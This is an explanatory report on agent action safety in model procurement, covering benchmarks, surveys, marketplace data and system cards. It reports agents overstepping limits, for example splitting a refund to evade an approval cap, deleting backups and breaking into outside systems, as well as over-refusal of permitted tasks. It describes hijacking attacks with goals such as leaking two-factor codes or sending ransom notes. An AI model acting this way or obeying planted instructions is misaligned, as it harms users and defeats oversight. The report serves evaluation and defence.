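# Agent action safety in the choice of AI models: what buyers weigh, what they can compare, and what is missing

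## What buyers choose when they choose a model, and how action safety is measured

A foundation model is a general AI model on which companies build other products. An agent combines such a model with software that connects it to tools such as email, a browser or a database, so that it can act as well as answer. Organizations choosing a model to run agents can compare capability, price and speed fairly easily. Action safety is harder to compare. It is how reliably an agent avoids taking harmful or unauthorized actions, as distinct from producing harmful text.

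Organizations buy models in several forms. Some use a model through an API, which lets their own software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's output. Others run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on machines they control. Many instead subscribe to a finished product, such as a customer-service assistant, whose seller has already chosen the model and may later replace it.

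Who decides depends on whether the buyer is choosing a model or a finished product. For a model used through an API or self-hosted, the engineers who build the agent usually draw up the shortlist and a technical manager makes the final choice, while security, legal and purchasing staff review the supplier and can delay the contract. The head of a customer-service department may choose a finished product with much less engineering advice, and may never learn which model it uses.

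### Safe text, unsafe action

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to settle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages and has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The shop has told it to ask a supervisor before refunding more than $100 on any order. A customer wants $480 back for a broken coffee machine. When someone describes this case to the model in a chat window, it correctly answers that the refund needs approval. But when the same model handles the request with its tools, it issues five refunds of $96 and sends the customer a polite, accurate email saying that the money is on its way. A filter that reads the email finds nothing wrong, because the problem is in the five tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to run a tool.

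By the time anyone looks at those calls, the money has gone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives as its first reason for treating agents separately from chatbots that software can withhold a harmful sentence but cannot take back a payment or a sent email.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) measured how often models make unsafe tool calls on requests they refuse in chat. The study gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests each in plain chat, then matching requests with tools available. It checked every tool call against fixed rules, such as one that flagged a call whose approval field read "skip_approval". Among the requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The models are small or old by current standards,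 and the tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Still, all five models showed a gap between chat and tool use, which a buyer can't detect from chat-refusal scores alone.

### What the tests count

Tests of action safety fall into three types. An agent that does nothing passes all three, so they must be paired with a measure of over-refusal.

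| Measure | What goes wrong at the refund desk | What testers count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to agent hijacking | Hidden text in a customer's receipt tells the agent to refund a stranger's card, and it does | Cases in which the attack reaches its goal | All attacked cases |
| Refusal of harmful tasks | An employee asks for refunds on made-up orders, and the agent obliges | Refusals, or how much of the harmful task the agent completes | All harmful tasks |
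| Avoidance of overreach | The agent splits $480 into five refunds to stay under its limit | Runs with at least one action beyond what the user authorized | All runs |
| Over-refusal | The agent declines a permitted $60 refund because the message mentions a stolen card | Permitted tasks that the agent drops out of misplaced caution | All permitted tasks |

**Hijacking.** In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in data that the agent reads make it act against its user. Much of the vocabulary comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates office, Slack, travel and banking environments with 97 ordinary user tasks. It pairs each task with every attacker's goal in the same environment, which gives 629 cases. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, as determined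 by code that checks the state of the environment afterwards. "Benign utility" is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. In 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, which *AgentDojo* attributes partly to weak models often failing at the attacker's task as well. A buyer needs both figures because a low attack success rate can mean that the agent is incompetent.

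**Harmful tasks.** These tests measure what an agent does when the user has bad intentions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 with variants. It reports a refusal rate and a harm score, which gives partial credit for each step of the malicious task that the agent carries out correctly. An agent that never refuses can still earn a low harm score if it keeps getting the steps wrong, so each task has a harmless counterpart that shows what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse. *AgentHarm* also checks all of an agent's messages for a refusal, because some agents refuse only after they have run several tools. An agent at the refund desk, for example, could make a payment before refusing.

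An agent **overreaches** when it takes actions its user did not authorize, which can happen without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task comes with a list of unauthorized actions, and a run counts as overreach if the agent takes at least one of them, whether or not it finishes the job or causes harm. The paper tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of surrounding software, and found overreach in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

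The 19.2% leaves out other kinds of overreach, because an AI judge looked only for the listed actions (a human checker agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 runs). Also, 118 of the 286 tasks contain a malicious injection, which makes them closer to hijacking than to overreach in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 matched pairs of tasks. In those, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut (23.5%), than under malicious ones (17.6%), so a shop would still have a problem even if it could trust all its customers.

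An unsafe rate can depend heavily on its denominator. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Its unsafe rate can correctly be reported as 11% of all harmful requests or 100% of those it acted on. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports unsafe behavior in 49% to 73% of "safety-vulnerable" tasks for models of that year, which is not comparable with a rate over all tasks.

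**Over-refusal.** Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 24 measure safety but not useful work, so they cannot distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction using sets of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow. Within each set, the tasks vary independently in how risky they look and whether the agent has permission to do them. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky.

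Some of the remaining 71.3% is ordinary failure rather than over-refusal. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-refusal only if the agent had a safe next step available, did not take it, and left evidence in the run that it had misjudged the risk or its permissions. The completion rate is a cruder measure, but it still separates models that would tie on a safety score. Like GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden tasks, but it completed 58.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, about twice GPT-5.5's share. For the shop, a lower completion rate means staff spend more time on refunds the agent should have paid.

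### Repeated attempts and clean records

A single failure rate says little until the buyer knows how often the agent will face the same test. Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to 63%. Even if the defense stops 99% of attempts, a thief who can send the refund agent 100 doctored receipts is more likely than not to get at least one through.

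Published attack success rates differ in how many tries they allow, and this difference is often easy to miss. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a common version of the rate counts a goal as reached if any of up to K responses succeeds, so it measures the share of goals reached, not the share of attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a comparison of one method's best result out of 392 with another method's single try. Allowing more tries raises almost any attack's score, even when the attack itself is no better.

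An early US government experiment showed the effect on an agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* dates from January 2025; CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at the US standards agency NIST. Its staff used the AgentDojo environments and an agent running on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. They chose five attacker's goals of very different weight:

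- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient;
- download and run a malicious script;
- send out a two-factor authentication code;
- send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day;
- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note.

The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average on single attempts. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

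The formula instead predicts that at p = 57%, 25 independent tries should almost always succeed. The discrepancy comes from averaging over dissimilar tasks. If the attacker eventually achieved four of the five goals but could never achieve the fifth, the average would level off at 80%, however many tries the attacker made. The formula therefore applies only to one kind of attack on one kind of task, and a buyer who uses it with a benchmark average will overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

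Overreach clusters in the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in every configuration. Agents finished the job within bounds in 75.7% of single runs. If the runs were independent, all three would succeed 43% of the time, but the observed figure was 63.6%. Some tasks go wrong nearly every time and others hardly ever, so it is worth finding out which kind the shop's refunds are.

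Real attackers make the formula wrong in the other direction, because they learn from failure. In the same 2025 work, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote adaptive attacks, which are revised against the model under test. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one reached 81%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the weakness remains. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on a competition with more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model was compromised at least once. Dziemian's account appears on the site of Gray Swan, which sells AI security services.

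The other calculation applies to tests with no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of p will complete n trial cases without a failure with probability (1−p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators call for it.

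If the shop sees no bad refunds in 200 trial cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 15 bad refunds a day at 1,000 refunds a day. If the 200 cases were copies of one attack, a rate of 1.5% would give an attacker with 100 tries a 78% chance of getting through. These are upper limits and the real rate may be far lower, but lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the trial, so a trial with 200 polite customers doesn't show how the agent would handle a thief.

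### The model and the software around it

Developers can train protections into a model, and they or the buyer can add others around it, such as classifiers and filters. Testing the model alone gives a model-level result, and testing it with the added protections gives a system-level result. The two results can differ widely. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed list of hijacking attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defense. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also cut the agent's success at ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, so few buyers would want to run the filtered system. When the testers generated new attacks against that system, 8.2% of them succeeded.

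Besides filters, a model is surrounded by a scaffold, the software that gives an agent its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents went out of scope on harmless programming chores, for example by deleting a backup of passwords during a tidy-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before it continues. The OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out, and the testers had switched off the permission checks that Claude Code can apply. Both points favour OpenHands slightly, but neither comes close to explaining a 25-fold difference.

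Scaffolds can also change which model looks better. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overstepping was about five percentage points lower than Claude Sonnet 5's when both ran in OpenAI's agent software. In Anthropic's agent software, the rates were 18.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.5% for Sonnet 5, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) offers some contrary evidence. Across six models and about 60,000 scored answers, two of three scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than a point. The third, which breaks a question into pieces and loses the answer options, lowered them by 7.3 points. But Gringras used question-and-answer tests of traits such as bias and truthfulness, where a scaffold has no permissions to grant or withhold. The averages also hide large differences between models. On a test of flattery, the third scaffold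 lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, and nothing in the action tests contradicts this.

A published score therefore measures a model in a particular scaffold, and how well it applies to an organization's own system depends on what the organization bought. A team that uses a model through an API writes much of its own scaffold, so any published score comes from a different one. A team that hosts an open-weight model gets whatever protection was trained into the weights and has to supply the filters itself. The buyer of a finished product gets the scaffold along with the model and needs a score for the whole product, for which a score for the underlying model is a rough substitute.

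The shop has a cheaper remedy than a better model. Its payment software could reject any refund that takes an order's total above $100 without a supervisor's code. The model might still try to split the refund as often as before, but the software would reject the second $96. Zhang and colleagues left such locks out of their tests so that every forbidden action stayed technically possible. Their rates therefore show what agents do when only an instruction forbids an action.

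## What buyers say they value and what they buy

Whether action-safety scores affect a purchase depends on what buyers look for. Much of the survey evidence on this comes from two venture capital firms that have invested in the leading developers, Menlo Ventures in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in OpenAI. Both firms disclose these investments in their reports.

In autumn 2024, companies most often gave "security and safety considerations" as their reason for moving to a new model, according to Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Menlo surveyed a different group the following summer and reported the result under the heading "Enterprises Switch Models for Performance, Not Price" (Menlo Ventures, 2025). The text of that report gives no percentages for people's reasons, but *Changing of the guard*, an article on the German technology news site heise,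 includes them and puts security and compliance a distant third. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) reports a third Menlo survey, and *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports one by a16z.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September–October 2024 | 600 US IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees | Reasons for moving to a new model | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42%, expanded capabilities 41% |
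| Menlo Ventures, June–July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers building AI applications, at companies with 5,000 or more employees and at startups with at least $5 million in funding | Reasons for switching providers | Performance 61%, price 36%, security and compliance 22% (as given by heise) |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | 495 US enterprise decision-makers | Models in use | Open-weight models 11% of use, Chinese ones 1% |
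| Wang and colleagues, published January 2026 | 100 senior executives at very large companies, not randomly sampled | Reasons for preferring closed models | Pace of improvement, shortage of in-house talent, data security |

### Whether concern about safety fell

The first two surveys differ too much to establish a trend, so their figures, 46% and then 22% nine months later, don't show that buyers' concern for safety halved.

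Safety ranked first among the four reasons in 2024, but the four were close to a tie. With a sample of 600, each figure has a margin of error of about four points either way. The percentages add up to 173% because respondents could give several reasons.

The share of respondents choosing performance may have risen from 42% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 because the list of options changed. In 2024 Menlo reported "performance" (42%) and "expanded capabilities" (41%) separately, while heise mentions only performance for 2025. Between 42% and 83% of the 2024 respondents chose at least one of the two, depending on how many chose both. The 61% falls within that range, so if the 2025 survey merged the two options, the figure could have risen without any change of opinion.

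If all 150 people answered, the drop in the share choosing security is too large for sampling error alone to explain. But it is unclear whether they all did. Only 11%, or about 16 people, had switched vendors in the past year, and if heise's figures describe only them, the 22% is three or four people. Menlo had also surveyed a different group. The earlier respondents were IT decision-makers at companies with as few as 50 employees, while the 2025 respondents build AI applications. Builders tend to compare models on what they can do, and often leave security to other staff. The option's wording had changed too, from "security and safety" to "security and compliance". The 2025 survey is fair evidence that people who build with models put performance first, but it can't establish a trend.

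Performance may have driven buyers' choices in 2024 as well, whatever reasons they gave. Anthropic's share of enterprise use doubled that year, from 12% to 24%, and Menlo attributes this partly to companies moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the state of the art. Answers about price depended heavily on the question. In the same survey, 44% named price as a reason to change models, but only 1% raised it as a concern in choosing AI applications, where return on investment (30%) and fit with the company's industry (26%) came first. Answers about safety could depend on the question just as much.

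Each investor's survey also puts the developer that investor has backed ahead. In Menlo's 2025 survey, Anthropic had 32% of enterprise use and OpenAI had 25%. In a16z's, 78% of companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's. Both can be true because Menlo measured shares of use and included startups, while a16z counted the companies using each developer's models and left startups out. Still, Menlo has an interest in the message that performance matters more than price, since Anthropic's models cost more than most.

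Organizations with less stake in the results have also run surveys, but on other questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Adoption Survey H1 2025* (2025), from a benchmarking company, covers which model families organizations use and where they plan to deploy agents. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an academic survey of individual users, includes a question on how they would likely react to a 25% price rise. Of 69 people paying for ChatGPT, 44% said they would keep their plan and 20% said they would switch to a competitor.

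### What the surveys mean by safety

Menlo's reports do not define "safety". a16z's reports have the clearest wording, and they use "security" to mean the security of a company's data. In 2024 a16z found that control, including control over proprietary data, far outweighed cost as a reason to adopt open models. a16z (2025) again linked open models at larger companies to data security and compliance, because companies could run them on their own premises. By January 2026 data security had become a reason to prefer *closed* models, which Wang and colleagues call surprising. Over roughly the same period, the share of companies comfortable with models hosted by their developers rose from about 40% to about 80%.

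So the same worry supported opposite choices two years apart. That makes sense if the worry is about who holds the data and whether the buyer trusts them, which has little to do with how an agent behaves. A developer can promise the refund shop to store card details securely, never train on them and delete them after 30 days, and its model may still split a $480 refund into five smaller ones. The promise also doesn't rule out every leak, since a hijacked agent can email the card details out.

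None of the four surveys reports a question about harmful or unauthorized actions by agents. The closest is Menlo's 2024 list of reasons AI pilots failed, which included implementation costs (26%), data privacy (21%), disappointing returns (18%) and hallucinations (15%).

Timing explains part of the gap, because few companies had agents to ask about. Menlo found agent designs in 12% of AI implementations in 2024. A year later, Tully and colleagues classed 16% of enterprise deployments and 27% of startup deployments as true agents, a count that excluded systems that follow a fixed sequence of steps. They also predicted that customers would soon demand ways to govern agents' decisions, and named a company in which Menlo had invested as a likely beneficiary.

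Many respondents may also have had no choice of model. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI uses ready-made, up from 53% a year earlier. For most of those, the seller picks the model, so a question about reasons for changing models goes to someone who doesn't make that decision.

A better survey would make buyers weigh safety against price. It could ask them to choose between two models that do the refund desk's work equally well, one of which exceeds its limit in 1 run out of 100 and the other in 1 out of 500. The survey would vary how much more the second model costs, and the price at which buyers stopped choosing it would show how much they valued the added safety. Asking them to tick "safety" on a list can't show that, because they don't have to give up anything to tick it.

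### What marketplace data show about price

Purchases are stronger evidence of buyers' preferences than questionnaires. The most studied public record of purchases comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to hundreds of models from different suppliers. It publishes how much text each model processes, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Buyers can switch models there with little effort, so their preferences should show up quickly in this data. Menlo has a stake in OpenRouter too.

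*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use of 249 models there from January to April 2025. Buyers took up improved models within weeks, and the popular apps Fradkin examined each used several models side by side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 per million tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4% against 72.9%). The comparison favors Claude because Google at first limited how much developers could use Gemini. But Claude's popularity at that price still needs explaining, and Fradkin suggests brand, better integration with coding tools, or qualities that benchmarks miss. Careful behavior with tools could be one of those qualities, but usage figures alone can't separate its effect from that of habit.

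Fradkin left open how demand responds to price, and two later papers give very different answers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Three of the five authors work at OpenRouter and two at a16z. They plotted models' prices against their use and found an almost flat line, on which a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and estimated that a 10% price cut brings slightly more than 10% extra use in the short run. (Fradkin has an interest of a kind here as well: Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a seminar notice, gives Fradkin's post as principal economist at Amazon, which sells access to AI models.)

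Economists express this as a price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is e, use varies with the price p as

use ∝ p^(−e).

Aubakirova and colleagues' line corresponds to a price elasticity (e) of about 0.06, which means halving the price raises use by 4%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that e is just above 1, which means halving the price roughly doubles use.

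The flat line compares different models, which probably explains most of the discrepancy. More expensive models are usually better, so buyers' preference for quality can offset their dislike of high prices and leave the line flat, even though each developer would lose customers by charging more. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues, which they call preliminary, comes closer to measuring what happens when a price changes. If it is right, a developer that charged 10% more to pay for safer agents would lose about 9% of its usage, unless buyers could see the added safety and valued it.

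Buyers seem to spend their savings on capability. In a later journal version of the same work, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis describe firms upgrading to more capable models as prices fall. In a passage quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they report that the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

### The turn to cheaper models

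Buyers on OpenRouter have become less willing to pay for the best model since those studies. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which buyers can use only through a supplier's service, handled 80% of tokens at about six times the price of open ones. (Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.) *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US developers accounted for only 23% of traffic, although their total use was still growing. The 23% excludes other developers' closed models, so the share of all closed models fell by less than 57 points.

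Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in August that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models below the state of the art. The six models that carried most of the traffic delivered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. Many buyers evidently accept a weaker model for a discount of that size, so they are unlikely to pay more for a safety advantage they can't measure.

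OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however. The marketplace handled just under 1% of the world's model use when Nagle and Yue studied it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that they do not include large enterprises with negotiated contracts.

Inertia matters more inside those enterprises. In Menlo's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, six times as many as had changed vendors. Wang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's customers still ran older models that "work well enough", and that 65% of companies preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Such a company is usually deciding whether to accept its current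 supplier's next version, so a comparison of the old and new versions' unauthorized actions would be more useful to it than a ranking of the whole market.

Some large companies have nonetheless turned to cheap models from China. In November 2025, Tully and colleagues put Chinese open-weight models at only 1% of enterprise use, but noted that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen and that the coding tool Cursor had built its own model on Qwen. They also found that use of Qwen, Kimi and other Chinese models was rising rapidly among startups and independent developers. Enterprises remained particularly cautious, so two well-known adopters can't show how common the practice is among large companies.

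That caution has some support, since some Chinese models have done badly in US government hijacking tests. But ruling out models by country of origin would not help a buyer choose among the rest.

### What speed costs

Buyers can compare what different speeds cost for the same open-weight model, because several companies may host it, each at its own price. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, sent test questions to competing hosts of six open-weight models and repeated the measurements after 13 and 43 days. For the same model and task, prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8 and latency (the delay in answering) by a factor of up to 68.

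More expensive hosts tended to be faster. Price and latency were negatively correlated in all 21 combinations of model and task that He and colleagues tested at full scale. The median rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that each higher price came with a shorter delay. Price had almost no relation to accuracy (+0.05) or availability (0.00). The comparison is only between hosts of the same model, so it doesn't show that a more expensive *model* is faster than a cheap one.

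A buyer can use such measurements to work out how much a deadline adds to the cost. He and colleagues did this for 12 combinations of model and task, starting from the cheapest host of acceptable quality. Requiring an answer within ten seconds added 19% to the cost, and requiring one within a second raised it 2.6 times. In half of the combinations, no acceptable host could answer within a second.

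No such sum is possible for action safety, because He and colleagues did not measure it. Their results also raise a doubt about published safety scores for open-weight models. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B did almost as well as the others on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Hosts run the same model in different ways, for example by storing its parameters less precisely to save computing power. If such differences can ruin a model's reasoning, they might also change how it uses tools, so a shop that rents an open-weight model would need a safety result from its own host.

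### Buyers' reaction to the incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If buyers cared about action safety and could act on it, some might have changed models.

Evidence that they did is hard to find. The a16z survey came too early to show it, and OpenRouter's July figures predate most of the disclosures. Later usage data would need careful interpretation, because cheap models were already taking share from both companies for other reasons. Buyers also had no obvious alternative, since both leading suppliers were involved and switching between them would have solved little.

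The trade press has mostly carried advice. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers how companies can limit agents' autonomy, contain failures and recover from mistakes. In October, Alspach's *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (2026) quoted executives who said that businesses can no longer assume a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. The executives work for technology vendors and service firms, some of which stand to gain from extra spending on security. They also conceded that the incidents might not apply broadly to companies that don't test advanced models' hacking skills. A company that followed all this advice could keep its model and give it fewer permissions, and market-share figures would not show the change.

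## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their agents' actions

A company deciding whether to accept its supplier's next model can start with the system card, the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they grade, so the conditions of each test matter as much as the score.

Cards are not always published when models go on sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with a card on November 9, 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, but on November 24 OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page showed no card for it among the recent updates.

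A buyer can compare the two companies using three system cards, for Claude Opus 5 (July), Claude Fable 5.1 (September) and GPT-6 Astra (September). Each Fable model has a counterpart called Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards on biology and hacking, and which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations. Results for Mythos without added safeguards therefore also describe the model underlying Fable.

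### What a 2% hijacking rate means

Both companies report a hijacking test from Gray Swan, the security firm behind the public attack competition. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has 28 scenarios. In each, an agent writing code, operating a computer or using other tools reads a hidden instruction to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

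| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | What independent attempts would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The last column applies the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1−p)^15, to the single-attempt rate. All three models did better than the formula predicts. Rounding can't explain the whole gap for Opus 5, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The gap is probably there because attacks succeed far more easily in some scenarios than in others, as in CAISI's experiment. For 100 attempts, the formula gives 18% for Opus 5, which is probably too high for these attacks.

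The figure could still understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the attacks come from a fixed list. Anthropic itself warns that such lists can give a false sense of security.

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through public endpoints, which may include safeguards. If anything, this favored the rivals. But Anthropic also selected the attacks, so a skeptical buyer would want a second test of Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one, with a worse result for Sol. Using 1,810 Gray Swan attacks from two rounds of the competition, OpenAI found that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra.

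Sol took both versions of the test, so its results allow a rough conversion between them. Sol's rate was 1.35 times as high on OpenAI's version (27.0 against 20.0). If the same ratio held for Opus 5, its 2.0% would become 2.7%, about a third of Astra's rate. This estimate is crude because the newer attacks may work better on some models than on others, and OpenAI notes that its figures for older models can come from later versions of them. Astra also had safeguards switched on, while Opus 5 did not. Even so, the gap is large enough that Opus 5 was probably harder to hijack than Astra with attacks of this kind.

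Anthropic reports in its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that the model did better on this test than any earlier Claude model. The card explains that the hijacking tests reflect a feature of the finished product, in which a classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may therefore account for part of the score.

### One model in several settings

The Gray Swan test mixes coding, computer use and other tools in one figure. Anthropic also tested each setting separately with adaptive attacks. These are the rates with extended thinking on and no added safeguards:

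| Setting | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Operating a computer through its screen (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 7.14% |
| Web browsing (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 was 66 times as easy to hijack in a browser as in a coding environment. In June, Anthropic had reported that the model achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan hijacking test. A team that chose it for a browser agent because of that result, and added no safeguards of its own, would have been more exposed to hijacking than it expected. Sonnet 5 was the safest of the four models in coding and browsing but third safest at operating a computer, so no single hijacking score could rank these models for every buyer.

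The averages also don't show how the failures are spread across scenarios. When Opus 5 was operating a computer, 0.54% of attacks succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800 attempts. All the successes came from one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The other 13 scenarios had 200 attempts each, and none succeeded. In coding, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios. A buyer with one narrow task would want to know whether it resembles a scenario where attacks succeeded, and neither average shows that.

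The coding figures may also make Opus 5 look safer than it is. Anthropic's attacker trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, then applied what it had learned to Opus 5, so it was not fully adaptive. In earlier cards, Anthropic also reported a contest in which people attacked the newest model directly, but it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when that model's card came out.

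Extended thinking takes more time and tokens, but it had no consistent effect on safety, so buyers can't assume that paying for it makes an agent harder to hijack. For Opus 4.8, thinking cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). For Opus 5, the differences were small in all three settings.

Safeguards around the model made a much bigger difference to browsing. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" that checks what the agent reads for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous tool calls. With it on, none of the 1,290 browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. By the rule of three, that puts the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.2%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent, and counting only the 129 scenarios raises the limit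 to 2.3%.

Those tests ran inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which always uses at least the check on incoming text. A shop that subscribes to Cowork can therefore disregard the 29.7%, which matters for shops that build their own browser agents on the API without comparable protection.

### Overreach at the office

OpenAI's closest match to the refund desk is a set of tasks in email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The testers made instructions vague, records easy to confuse and permissions complicated, but left a safe way to finish every task. They ran the models with and without the confirmation policy that OpenAI's users get by default, a set of instructions on when an agent must stop and ask for approval, for example before a purchase.

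| Unintended outcome | Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Off | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any | On | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | Off | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transaction | On | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | Off | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | On | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
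| Destructive action | Off | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | On | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Giving Sol the policy cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, almost as low as the 6.8% for Astra without the policy. A business still using Sol could get most of the benefit of switching to Astra by writing better instructions.

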